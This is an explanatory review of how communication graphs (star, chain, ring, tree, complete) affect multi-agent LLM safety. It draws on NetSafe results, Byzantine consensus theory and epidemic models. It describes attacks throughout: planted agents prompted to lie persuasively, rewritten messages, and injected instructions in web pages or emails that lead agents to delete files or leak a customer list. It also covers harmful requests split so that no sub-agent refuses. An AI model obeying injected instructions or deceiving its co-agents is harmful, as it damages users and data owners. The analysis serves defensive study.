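# How communication topology shapes the safety of multi-agent LLM systems: star, chain, ring and complete graphs under attack

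## Agents, message graphs and the ways they are attacked

A multi-agent LLM system is a group of programs, called agents, that are each built on a large language model (LLM) and work on a task by sending one another messages. Each agent has a role written into its instructions, its own memory and sometimes tools such as a web browser. Developers use these systems to write software, answer research questions and handle customer requests. A system's communication topology is the pattern of which agents may send messages to which others. Some systems route everything through a coordinating agent, some pass the work down a line of agents, and some let every agent talk to every other.

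The choice of topology affects what happens when an agent lies or a message carries a hostile command, but researchers disagree about how. *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that the chain, or line, was the safest topology for checking facts, while *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) found that it was the easiest to corrupt in a simulated customer-service office.

### One task from first answers to final output

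Six agents might have to decide whether a statement is true, such as "The Danube flows into the Black Sea." In the procedure of Yu and colleagues, each agent first answers alone, giving a verdict, a reason and a note for its own memory. These solo answers are the first of ten rounds. In each later round, an agent reads the verdicts and reasons of the agents that may send to it, along with the original question and its own last response, and answers again. A neighbour can therefore persuade an agent to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

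That experiment ends with six separate verdicts, but a system in use has to give its user one answer. Designers produce that answer in different ways. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) takes a plurality vote over the agents' last answers. *Exchange-of-Thought* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tries two stopping rules. Under one, an agent leaves the exchange once it has given the same answer twice in a row; under the other, everyone stops when a majority agrees. Other systems appoint a judge, an extra agent that reads the debate and decides. The method matters under attack because a lie that sways two agents out of seven doesn't change the result of a vote if the other five hold firm, but it may decide the answer if one of the two is the judge.

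Many systems divide the work among agents instead of having them debate. *Magentic-One* (2024) presents a system of that name in which an Orchestrator directs four specialists: WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer reads files, Coder writes programs and ComputerTerminal runs them. The Orchestrator drafts a plan, splits it into sub-tasks and calls the specialists in turn. According to *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025), it also tracks progress, and if the team stalls for several steps, it reflects on the failure and writes a new plan. As the central agent, the Orchestrator also produces the final output.

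In a debate, every agent has the whole question, but agents that divide the work may also divide the facts. The customer-service office of Li and colleagues has five agents (customer-facing, database, policy, transaction and supervisor), each with access only to the records or powers its role requires. The supervisor's decision therefore rests on partitioned information, meaning facts that only the agent reporting them can check.

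### Five graphs

Mathematically, a topology is a directed graph, written *G* = (*V*, *E*). The agents make up *V*, and *E* lists the one-way connections between them, called channels, each as an ordered pair. The channel (*u*, *v*) lets *u* send messages to *v*, so two agents that can write to each other have two channels between them. The table gives the five common graphs for six agents, A to F.

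| Graph | Who sends to whom | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Star | A, the hub, exchanges messages with each of the others, who have no channels among themselves | 10 |
| Chain | A sends to B, B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F | 5 |
| Ring | As in the chain, and F also sends to A | 6 |
| Tree | A exchanges messages with B and C, B with D and E, C with F | 10 |
| Complete graph | Every agent exchanges messages with every other | 30 |

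Magentic-One's message graph is a star. The graph leaves out a shared ledger that, according to *SentinelAgent* (2025), all the agents can read. A false entry in that ledger could reach a specialist without the hub sending it.

ChatDev and MetaGPT, two frameworks for writing software, are the usual examples of a chain. *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes both. MetaGPT assigns its agents the roles of product manager, architect, engineer and tester, and they work in turn to make a requirement into a program. In ChatDev, work passes from design to coding to testing.

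Li and colleagues name no framework that uses a ring and mention only debates in which agents speak in rotation. The Relay mode of Exchange-of-Thought is a clear example of a ring. It numbers the models and arranges them in a circle, and each model receives the reasoning of the one before it and passes its own to the next. With six models, a message from A takes one step to reach B and five to reach F.

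A tree has supervisors under supervisors. AutoGen, a toolkit for programming conversations among agents, produces one when a conversation contains further conversations inside it.

The complete graph, which many papers call a mesh, is the usual topology for multi-agent debate, which *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) introduced. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* uses a short version in which all agents answer alone, then each reads all the others' answers and may revise once. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies of debate and found that 72.2% of the designs connect every agent to every other (including debates between just two agents). They attribute this to convention; few studies had compared the alternatives.

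A framework's name does not reliably indicate its communication graph, because one framework can support several. AutoGen's nested conversations form a tree, but *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) classifies AutoGen's GroupChat mode as a network of equals with no controller. CrewAI, another framework, offers both a sequential and a hierarchical process.

Papers also use the same graph name for different structures. In *COOP²* (2026), the agents in a "chain" speak in order, but each broadcasts to all later agents. With six agents, that makes 15 channels instead of 5, and the last speaker hears the first one directly. *Topology Matters* (2025), a study of leaked memory, lets agents talk in both directions along a chain. It also separates a pure star from a "star-ring", where the outer agents are also linked to their neighbours.

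The "Star Graph" in NetSafe appears to be a star-ring, in which the agents around the hub are also connected in a ring, so the paper's results for stars probably describe a denser graph than a pure star. Yu and colleagues report a network efficiency of 0.833 for it (the average, over all pairs of agents, of one divided by the distance between them). With six agents, a star-ring has this efficiency, while a pure star has an efficiency of 0.667.

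The timing of agents' turns is another separate choice. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested a chain in which agents act in a fixed order and each works from the previous agent's output. In NetSafe's chain, all the agents answer in every round and can revise their answers. Later agents can therefore correct an early mistake in NetSafe's chain, whereas in a one-way pipeline their objections never reach the agent that made it.

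### Where the hostile element enters

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by which boundary fails first, such as the boundary between user and agent, between agent and tool, or between two agents. Experiments on topology cover four cases, which differ in what the attacker must control.

A planted agent is an agent inside the system that works for the attacker. Yu and colleagues made one by adding instructions to its system prompt, the text that defines an agent's role. Their planted agent gives a wrong answer with an invented reason, and if its neighbours disagree, it changes its argument to persuade them. The attacker's position is the planted agent's place in the graph. All positions in a complete graph are alike, but in a six-agent star the hub has five outgoing channels and each outer agent has one, so *Don't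 Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) treats attackers at the hub and at outer positions as separate cases.

In a message-alteration attack, the sender and receiver are both honest, but the attacker changes the text in transit. Li and colleagues intercept one channel at a time and have a language model rewrite its messages into something relevant, plausible and false. In their worked example, rewriting one message from the database agent turns a correct "deny" into "approve". They use this method to measure the effect of a falsehood entering at a given point, and do not assume that a real attacker could rewrite every channel.

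Planting an agent and altering a message both cause an honest agent to read a lie, but they can affect different numbers of channels. In a one-way ring, the two attacks are nearly equivalent because each agent has only one outgoing channel. In a complete graph of six agents, a planted agent sends messages on five channels, while an altered message corrupts one of the thirty channels and leaves its receiver with four clean ones. This difference alone can change the result of a comparison between graphs.

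An attacker without access to the system can put hostile text in a web page, a file or a tool's output that an honest agent will read. Such text is called an injected message, as is hostile text inserted by altering a channel. The agent that reads the web can seldom do much damage itself, so the text has to reach an agent that can. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) traces one such route. A browsing agent picks up an instruction that looks like an ordinary sub-task and reports it to a supervisor. The supervisor forwards it to a planner, and the planner tells the file manager to delete a file. This attack only requires a path to one agent that will carry out the command, whereas an agent planted to lie usually has to out-argue honest agents.

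Finally, the user may be the attacker, a case that Hagag and colleagues study. The user asks for something harmful while the agents are honest and their messages unaltered, so safety depends on whether any agent refuses. An orchestrator may split a request that a single agent would have refused into clicks and form entries, and hand these to specialist agents that never see the whole request. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (2025) likewise argues that sub-agents given only small, isolated instructions cannot judge what those instructions add up to.

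### What counts as harm

Many papers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. Each study uses its own definition of that result, so equal rates in two papers may describe quite different events. Most of the figures are based on four measures.

The main measure in *NetSafe* is the honest agents' average accuracy, which is how often each agent answers correctly, averaged over all agents except the planted one. It shows how far a lie has spread through the group, whatever the group finally decides.

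Measuring the correctness of the final output leaves out the views of individual agents. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful when the system gets a task right without interference and wrong with it. Requiring a correct answer without interference keeps a weak system's ordinary mistakes from being attributed to the attacker.

Completion of a harmful task is the measure used when a task has no correct answer, only an outcome that should not happen. Hagag and colleagues sort each run into one of four outcomes: refusal at the planning stage, refusal by an agent that has already received its part of the work, some harmful actions that fall short of the goal, and completion of the goal. A yes-or-no score can hide the third outcome, even though a half-finished fraud may already have done damage.

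An attack's reach is the set of agents it affected or secrets it exposed. For self-copying attacks, researchers plot the share of infected agents against the number of rounds. *Topology Matters* studies secrets that leak from one agent's private memory to other agents.

A group of agents can reach the right answer even though one of them has carried out an attacker's instruction. In a hypothetical case, six agents, A to F, handle refunds for a shop, connected in a star with A as the hub. A customer asks for a refund on a heater bought 40 days ago, which should be refused because the limit is 30 days. The customer's email contains hidden text with a false claim that the limit is now 60 days and an instruction for any agent with an email account to send the customer list to an outside address. B reads the email and passes it to A, which forwards it to the other agents. B, C and D accept the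 new limit, while E and F, which have the policy document, answer no. A sides with E and F and refuses the refund, but by then C has sent the customer list.

The final output is correct, so the attack failed by that measure. Average accuracy is 50%, since three of the six honest agents ended up wrong. Whether the run completed a harmful task depends on whether the evaluator meant the undeserved refund or the theft. Measured by reach, the attack succeeded completely, because the hostile text got to every agent and the customer list was leaked.

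### Three claims about shape

Surveys and design papers repeat three ideas about which graphs are dangerous. These ideas are plausible, but people often state them without specifying the attack or the measure.

Risk concentrates in hubs. Motger and colleagues call the centre of a star a single point of failure, and *From Thinker to Society* warns that a compromised centre paralyses the whole network. *BlindGuard* (2025) points out that a corrupted outer agent can also mislead an honest hub, which then passes the falsehood to every other agent. But a hub can also make defence easier. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* stresses that all messages pass through the supervisor, so a designer can put the checks in one place. The safety of a hub therefore depends heavily on whether it examines the messages it receives or merely relays them.

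Another possible explanation is that chains fragment information. Hagag and colleagues suggest that agents in a chain may summarise or filter what they pass on. This could make the system less safe by removing a detail that would have made a later agent refuse, or safer by removing the attacker's instruction. Liang and colleagues saw a malicious pop-up fool the browsing agent in a nearly chain-shaped system, but the attack did not spread beyond that agent. The specialists around an orchestrator in a star also see only fragments, so the cause may be how designers divide the task rather than the shape of the graph.

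The last claim is that denser graphs tend to increase redundancy but also exposure. Redundancy is how far an agent can get the same information from several independent senders. Exposure is the number of senders or channels through which hostile text can reach it. In a complete graph of six agents with one planted, every honest agent receives the lie directly, but also receives messages from the four other honest agents. In a one-way chain, only the planted agent's successor receives the lie directly, but it has no second sender to compare it with.

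Yu and colleagues conclude that less connected graphs tend to be safer, while *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) warns that sparse rings and chains may be more open to local manipulation. Both could be right, for different attacks. Four honest neighbours help protect an agent against a false fact, provided they did not all get their information from the same poisoned page. They help much less against a command to delete a file, which succeeds as soon as one agent with the necessary access obeys.

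## What graph theory predicts about stars, chains, rings and complete graphs

Graph theory can quantify redundancy and exposure before anyone runs a language model. With six agents, A to F, and links that carry messages both ways, a chain has ten one-way channels and a ring has twelve.

### Distance from the attacker

The distance between two agents is the smallest number of steps a message needs to travel between them. In a chain of six agents, A to F, an attacker at A is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 steps from the others, a mean of 3. An attacker at C is 2, 1, 1, 2 and 3 steps away, a mean of 1.8. The mean is also 1.8 from any place in a ring of six and from an outer place in a star of six (one step to the hub, two to each of the other four agents). It is 1 from a star's hub or from any place in a complete graph.

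Moving the attacker from the end of a chain to the third place therefore shortens its mean distance to the other agents as much as joining the chain's ends into a ring. Position can matter more than shape, and an experiment that always puts the attacker at the end of the chain will make chains look safer than they are. The network efficiency that Yu and colleagues report is an average over all pairs of agents, so it doesn't show this difference. Position matters in large groups too. In simulations by Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*), overturning a convention took 3% of agents when they were placed at the hubs and 35% when they were placed at the least connected positions.

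In a one-way chain, an attacker at C can reach D, E and F but never A or B. In a one-way ring, the mean distance from any agent to the others is 3.

### Redundancy against exposure

Distance gives the earliest time at which a lie can arrive, but says nothing about what else the receiver hears. Suppose that each sender is bad with probability 0.1, independently of the others. An agent in a complete graph hears five senders, and the chance that at least one of them is bad is

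1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

The chance that three or more are bad is much smaller:

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.009.

The same agent thus has at least one bad sender 41% of the time, which is the relevant figure for an injected command. Most of its senders are bad only 0.9% of the time, and this figure applies to a false fact that the agent settles by majority.

In a chain where five stages feed a sixth and nobody checks their work, a single bad stage can replace everything that came before it, so the chain fails 41% of the time against either attack. In a star where the hub takes a majority of the five outer agents' answers, the hub is bad 10% of the time and an honest hub faces a bad majority in just under 1% of cases, so the star fails about 10.8% of the time. In a ring, an agent's two neighbours are both bad only 1% of the time, but exactly one is bad 18% of the time, and the agent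 then has to break the tie by its own judgement.

The complete graph resists false facts far better than the star, which resists them far better than the chain. But the complete graph is no better than the chain at resisting a command.

### What gets lost on the way

Agents that summarise messages will drop some details. If each hop keeps a given detail with probability 0.8, the detail has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of surviving the five hops from one end of a six-agent chain to the other. It has a 64% chance of surviving the two hops between outer agents in a star. Agents on opposite sides of a six-agent ring are three hops apart, so the detail has a 51% chance of surviving along one route, or 76% if it travels both ways round and the losses are independent.

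This loss weakens hostile messages and warnings alike, so the advantage goes to whoever is closer to the target agent. A hostile instruction that enters one hop before the agent with the bank account arrives 80% of the time, while a warning from the far end of the chain arrives 33% of the time. An attacker can also tell agents to repeat the message word for word. If that raises its chance of surviving each hop to 95%, it crosses the whole chain 77% of the time.

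### Agreement when some agents lie

The results so far concern averages, but computer scientists have also asked which networks guarantee that honest members will agree, whatever the dishonest ones send. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a group of generals, some of them traitors, who communicate by messenger. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent. A traitor, now usually called a Byzantine agent, may send anything, including different messages to different generals.

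Three generals cannot reliably agree if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports having heard "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases. Four generals can tolerate one traitor if each lieutenant passes on the order it received and then takes the majority of the three versions. In general, tolerating *f* liars takes at least 3*f* + 1 participants. Six agents can therefore tolerate at most one liar, since two would require seven.

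That bound assumes that everyone can talk to everyone. In other graphs, agreement also depends on the connectivity, the smallest number of agents whose removal disconnects the rest (for a complete graph, by convention, the number of agents minus one). Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, proved that agreement is possible if and only if the liars number less than a third of the participants and less than half the connectivity, so *f* liars require a connectivity of at least 2*f* + 1. In a ring, A's message reaches D by two routes, and if a liar on one of them changes it, D receives two contradictory versions and cannot tell which is correct. A third separate route would let D accept the majority version. According to Dolev (1981), in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, the same two conditions apply even if the participants don't know the shape of their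 network.

| Graph | Connectivity | Liars tolerated without signatures | Liars tolerated with signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | None | Only liars at the ends, who cannot cut honest agents apart |
| Ring | 2 | None | Any one; more if they sit side by side |
| Star | 1 | None | Any number of outer agents, but not the hub |
| Complete graph | 5 | One | Any number |

A "none" in the table means that no procedure is guaranteed to withstand the cleverest possible liar, though some lies may still fail in a chain, ring or star. Six agents can tolerate one liar with only nine of the complete graph's fifteen links. Two triangles, A-B-C and D-E-F, joined by the links A-D, B-E and C-F, have the required connectivity of 3. For one-way channels, Tseng and Vaidya (2012) note in *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* that the 3*f* + 1 bound still holds but the connectivity condition is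 no longer necessary.

Signatures change the results because they prevent liars from misquoting others. If every message carries a signature that nobody can forge, Lieutenant 2 cannot invent a "retreat" order, and a commander who signs two different orders is caught once the lieutenants compare copies. Lamport and colleagues showed that, however many liars there are, the honest agents then need only stay connected to one another. In a star with signatures, five corrupt outer agents cannot stop an honest hub from following the procedure, but one corrupt hub isolates everybody. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes a similar weakness in systems where a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it. Only one leader's proposal is considered per round, so several corrupt leaders in a row can delay agreement for a long time.

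A signature proves who wrote a message, not that the message is true. If a corrupt policy agent signs a false refund limit, the procedure ensures that all honest agents work from the same false limit. A signature also covers only the exact text. If a hub paraphrases five reports into one summary, it produces a new message with its own signature, and the outer agents must again trust the hub. Signatures do help against altered messages, because the receiver can detect the change and discard the message. Without signatures, Lamport and colleagues note, the other participants cannot distinguish a faulty line from a faulty participant, so one altered channel can count as the single fault that a complete graph of six tolerates.

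### Agents that hear only their neighbours

These procedures require participants to relay one another's messages faithfully and keep track of the routes, whereas agents in a debate just read their neighbours' answers and revise their own. In *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) studied machines that do much the same with numbers, each repeatedly averaging its value with its neighbours' values. They point out that a single participant that never changes its value can eventually pull all the others to that value.

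With plain averaging, then, every connected graph loses to one stubborn liar in the end, and topology only sets the speed. Suppose five honest agents start at 0, the liar stays at 1, and each honest agent takes the simple average of its own value and its neighbours' in every round. After ten rounds, the honest agents have moved this far towards the lie:

| Liar's position | Mean distance to the others | Honest agents' mean value |
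|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 1 | 1.00 |
| Complete graph | 1 | 0.84 |
| Third place in a chain | 1.8 | 0.69 |
| Ring | 1.8 | 0.64 |
| Outer place in a star | 1.8 | 0.48 |
| End of a chain | 3 | 0.33 |

Distance gets the broad order right but doesn't account for how many other agents each agent hears. A lying hub does more damage than a liar in a complete graph, although both are one step from everyone, because the outer agents of a star hear only the hub. A lying outer agent has little influence because it speaks only to the hub, which also hears four honest agents.

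LeBlanc and colleagues' remedy is a filter in which each agent discards up to *F* of the values above its own and up to *F* of those below, then averages the rest. *F* is the number of liars the filter is meant to withstand. High connectivity doesn't guarantee that agents using the filter will agree. In the two joined triangles, suppose A, B and C start at 0 and D, E and F at 1, with *F* = 1 and no liars. Each agent discards the value of its one neighbour in the other triangle as extreme and keeps its starting value. The two triangles therefore never agree, even though the graph satisfies Dolev's conditions for one liar.

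LeBlanc and colleagues instead use a property called *r*-robustness. A graph is *r*-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with *r* or more neighbours outside its group. The chain, ring, star and joined triangles are only 1-robust, while the complete graph of six is 3-robust. To withstand *F* liars that send the same value to everyone, a graph must satisfy a stricter version of (*F* + 1)-robustness, which also counts how many agents have enough outside neighbours. The chain, ring and star fail this condition even for one such liar, while the complete graph meets it for two. Lamport and colleagues' bound allows only one liar in the complete graph because it covers liars that can tell different neighbours different things.

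### When hostile text spreads like an infection

A message that gets agents to pass it on behaves less like a vote than like a disease. Suppose an agent that carries the text passes it along each link at rate β and drops it at rate δ. Let *x* be the list of probabilities that each agent carries the text, and let *M* be the adjacency matrix, a six-by-six table with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 elsewhere. While carriers are rare,

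d*x*/d*t* ≈ (β*M* − δ*I*)*x*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. A pattern of infection that matches an eigenvector of *M*, with eigenvalue λ, grows at the rate βλ − δ. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue is the first to grow, so the text spreads when β/δ exceeds about 1/λ_max.

The largest eigenvalue is 1.80 for the chain, 2 for the ring, √5 ≈ 2.24 for the star and 5 for the complete graph. The thresholds are therefore about 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.20. At β/δ = 0.3, the text should spread in the complete graph and die out in the other three.

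The threshold is only a rough guide for six agents. The equation treats neighbours' states as independent, but an agent that has just picked up the text has at least one neighbour that already carries it, so some of its attempts to pass it on are wasted. Chance also matters a lot in a small group. At β/δ = 0.3, the text has a 40% chance of disappearing before it spreads beyond its first carrier in a complete graph, even though that graph is above its threshold. In a star, which is below its threshold, the chance is also 40% if the text starts at the hub, and 77% if it starts at an outer agent. If agents never drop the text, because it stays in their memory for the whole task, δ is zero and there is no threshold. The text then eventually reaches every agent in any connected graph, though sooner in some graphs than in others.

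### Copies of one model make the same mistakes

The 0.9% figure for a bad majority assumed that senders fail independently, but language models don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. For one pair of closely related models it was 97%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though on 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

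Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned such overlap into an effective number of voters. If *k* voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine models from seven families, judging how pairs of sentences relate, had a correlation of 0.39 and were worth 2.18 votes. Five of them were worth 1.96. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

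The five-sender calculation can be redone with that correlation, using a standard method also used in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from three models. For each question, the method draws a hidden error rate that all the voters share, then lets them err independently at that rate. With an average error rate of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.39, the chance of a bad majority rises from 0.9% to about 7.4%. With complete correlation, it would be 10%, the same as for a single sender. The 7.4% figure depends on how the errors cluster, and a normal approximation from *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives about 3% for the same inputs.

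Correlation also lowers exposure. Bad senders tend to appear together, so the chance of encountering at least one falls from 41% to about 24%. The complete graph loses much of its advantage against false facts but becomes somewhat safer against commands.

Many multi-agent systems run copies of one model, and the copies' errors are probably more alike than those of the different models Kohli measured. Giving the copies different role instructions might make their errors less alike, but Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the prompts and sampling settings did not add much variety to a single model's outputs.

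The Byzantine conditions hold for any set of *f* faulty agents, whether or not their errors are correlated. But correlated errors undermine the designer's reason for expecting *f* to be small. A hostile web page that fools one copy of a model may well fool all six. If it does, no communication graph can protect the group, because no honest agents remain.

### Persuasion and free text

A majority rule gives every sender equal weight, but a language model can be swayed by their arguments, and a liar may argue better than an honest agent. Suppose a bad sender carries twice the weight of a good one. Two bad senders out of five then outweigh three good ones, and the failure rate rises from 0.9% to 8.1%, even with independent senders. If one bad sender can outweigh four good ones, the failure rate rises to 41%, and redundancy no longer helps. Persuasion can also help the defender, since one agent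 with a correct proof may win over several that are wrong.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that groups of seven LLM agents often did well with six malicious members, although the classical limit is two. But in their first experiment the "malicious" agents were weaker models that were often right. On maths questions, the average accuracy in the chain was 63% before the agents exchanged anything. It would have been at most 14% if six of the seven had always lied. The results therefore don't refute the classical limit, which concerns liars who send the worst possible messages. The test also used only ten questions per task, picked to separate strong models from weak ones.

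A later test in the same paper is more informative about topology. Six of the seven agents started out wrong, and a classifier estimated each agent's confidence from the model's internal activations. Agents then adopted the answers of more confident neighbours. All seven ended up correct in the complete graph and in a star with the good agent (the one that started out right) at the hub, compared with three (43%) in a chain and two (29%) in a star with a bad hub. These counts are what one would expect if the correct answer reached only the good agent's direct neighbours.

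The same method can use the confidence that agents report about themselves, and a dishonest agent can report any value. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) had one agent in seven always claim full confidence. On 30 commonsense questions, average accuracy in the complete graph fell from 69% to 14%. Lee and colleagues instead adapt LeBlanc and colleagues' filter to text. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself, discards up to *F* of those that score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. This rule kept accuracy in the complete graph at about 69%. Both tests used the same graph, so the difference came from how agents combined messages.

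The filter also worked with stronger models and more liars. Four honest agents running GPT-5.6-sol could each solve every problem in a set of competition mathematics alone. After six rounds with three liars, the honest majority was right on 10% of the problems under self-reported confidence and on 93% under the filter. Three liars in seven again exceeds the classical bound, but these agents could check a proposed solution themselves. The generals could not check an order, and an agent that receives partitioned information similarly cannot check what other agents tell it.

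Hagag and colleagues warn that guarantees based on fixed message meanings and obedience to a protocol may not transfer to agents that write to one another in ordinary language. Lamport and colleagues assume that every loyal general carries out the procedure correctly, but LLM agents may not. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents in a complete graph to settle on one number between 0 and 50. The agents had no stake in which number won. With no liars present, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement within 50 rounds. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, reached valid agreement in 75.4% of runs when its instructions did not mention possible traitors and 59.1% when they did.

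Adding liars mostly stopped the honest agents from agreeing and seldom led them to a bad value. This is partly because the liars had instructions to prevent agreement, not to promote a particular number. Both models are also small, and stronger ones may follow such a procedure more reliably.

None of this work properly tests the graph-theoretic conditions. Berdoz and colleagues used only complete graphs. Lee and colleagues compared three kinds of graph in their main experiments, all chosen because they were robust enough for the filter, and left out the star, chain and ring, where the theory predicts failure.

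## Experiments with one lying agent in a group discussion

Lee and colleagues left out the star, chain and ring, but Yu and colleagues tested all three in *NetSafe*, along with a tree and a complete graph. The paper appeared in October 2024 and in final form in July 2025. In each graph, six agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, discuss a question for ten rounds while one of them argues for a wrong answer. The results don't justify the paper's conclusion that less connected graphs are safer, because Yu and colleagues put the liar at the edge of some graphs and at the centre of others.

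### Ten rounds with one liar

The agents worked through 153 true-or-false factual statements, 127 multiple-choice commonsense questions and 113 school mathematics problems. All six update at the same time by the same rule. Let *Rᵢ*(*t*) be agent *i*'s response in round *t*, and let *Oᵢ*(*t*) be the answers and reasons of all the agents that send to *i*. Then

*Rᵢ*(*t*) = *M*(*sᵢ*, *q* + *Oᵢ*(*t* − 1) + *Rᵢ*(*t* − 1)),

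where *M* is the language model, *sᵢ* is the agent's system prompt, *q* is the question and the plus signs join pieces of text. The rule contains no vote count and no averaging, so each neighbour's influence depends on how the model responds to its argument.

The honest agents' prompt tells them to change their answer if they find another agent's reasoning valid, and otherwise to keep it. The liar's prompt supplies the wrong answer, which the liar must present as its own view.

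A published transcript from a complete graph with two liars shows the kind of argument they used. The agents were checking the statement that the first law of thermodynamics says energy cannot be created or destroyed. One liar called this misleading because it leaves out that energy changes form. An honest agent that had correctly answered "true" switched to "false" in the fourth round, giving the liar's objection as its reason, and still answered "false" in the tenth.

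The table gives the honest agents' average accuracy in per cent, over three runs.

| Graph | Facts, round 1 | Facts, round 10 | Facts, round 10, no liar | Commonsense, round 10 | Mathematics, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5 | 84.2 | 93.7 | 65.4 | 83.7 |
| Complete graph | 94.1 | 80.4 | 93.5 | 58.3 | 85.8 |
| Ring | 93.9 | 78.2 | 91.8 | 61.4 | 83.9 |
| Tree | 93.9 | 75.0 | 92.6 | 57.5 | 83.0 |
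| Star | 95.0 | 66.8 | 92.9 | 53.5 | 84.8 |

The paper's abstract reports a relative drop of 29.7% in the star's performance. Accuracy on factual statements fell by 28.2 percentage points, from 95.0% to 66.8%, over all ten rounds. After one exchange of messages, the star's accuracy was still 88.8%, and the five graphs were within 2.5 points of one another. Many debate systems stop after one or two exchanges, so the differences between graphs would be much smaller in those systems.

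On mathematics, the graphs ended within 2.8 points of one another, with the complete graph on top. Yu and colleagues report variances of around 10⁻³ across the three runs. If they measured accuracy as a fraction between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is about 3.2 percentage points per run, and the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.001 / 3) ≈ 0.026,

or 2.6 points. (On a percentage scale, a variance of 10⁻³ would be smaller than the effect of one changed answer in one run, so the fraction is the only sensible reading.) The whole spread on mathematics is therefore about one standard error, and the ranking there means very little.

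On the factual statements, the star scored 8.2 points below the next-worst graph. That gap is more than three standard errors, so the star's last place is probably real. The chain's 6-point lead over the ring is also fairly solid. But the 2.2-point gap between the complete graph and the ring could easily be chance, and it nearly disappears when each graph is compared with its own runs without a liar. In that comparison, the liar lowered the complete graph's score by 13.1 points and the ring's by 13.7.

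The lying agent did little harm in mathematics, although Yu and colleagues had expected multi-step problems to be easier to corrupt. A plausible explanation is that an agent can redo a calculation but can't work out a fact it doesn't remember.

The liar also lied less than its instructions required. In the chain, ring and star, Yu and colleagues found that its accuracy on factual statements rose by an average of 36 points in the second round, then settled near 50%. They take this as a sign that the group can correct a liar. Because the liar was right about half the time, these figures probably understate the effect of a more stubborn one.

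### More liars, stereotypes and harmful text

The complete graph came second on factual statements with one liar, but its accuracy fell to 58.5% with two, almost as low as the star's 57.0%. The tree scored 63.4%, the ring 71.7% and the chain 81.4%. With the second liar, each honest agent in the complete graph heard two liars and three honest agents, instead of one liar and four honest agents.

The chain lost less than three points when a second liar was added, possibly because of where that liar sat. In the transcripts with two liars, the liars are the first two agents in the numbering. If the same was true in the chain, the second liar sat next to the first, and still only one honest agent heard a lie directly. Two liars at opposite ends, or one in the middle, might have done more damage.

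In the most extreme case, five of the six agents in a complete graph lied, arguing for wrong answers to mathematics problems. The honest agent still solved 44.3% of the problems, compared with 89.4% when no agent lied.

With one liar and factual statements, the star's accuracy was 66.8% with five honest agents, 74.9% with seven and 71.1% with nine, so both larger stars did better than the original. In their introduction, Yu and colleagues start this series at 75.0% instead of 66.8% and conclude that growth can make a system less safe. The 75.0% is the tree's score in the main results.

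Other evidence on group size is mixed. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) put one adversarial agent in a conversation with either one or nine honest agents and privately probed the honest agents' beliefs. The adversary wrote half of the messages in the two-agent conversation and a tenth in the larger group. Adding honest agents protected some models, made others worse and changed little on average. This comparison used only ten questions per model and dataset, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

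When Yu and colleagues replaced false facts with stereotypes, one liar barely changed the other GPT-4o-mini agents' answers. The agents judged 103 statements such as "All parents who don't discipline their children are failures", and the honest ones finished with at least 99.8% accuracy in every graph. Instead, the honest agents influenced the liar, whose accuracy rose from 4.7% to 22.8% in the complete graph but peaked at 10.9% in the tree.

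We can't tell which graph is safer from scores so close to 100%, and the immunity did not extend to other models. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test with Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, the honest agents' scores fell from 95–96% to 69.3% in the chain, 70.3% in the complete graph and 72.7% in the tree.

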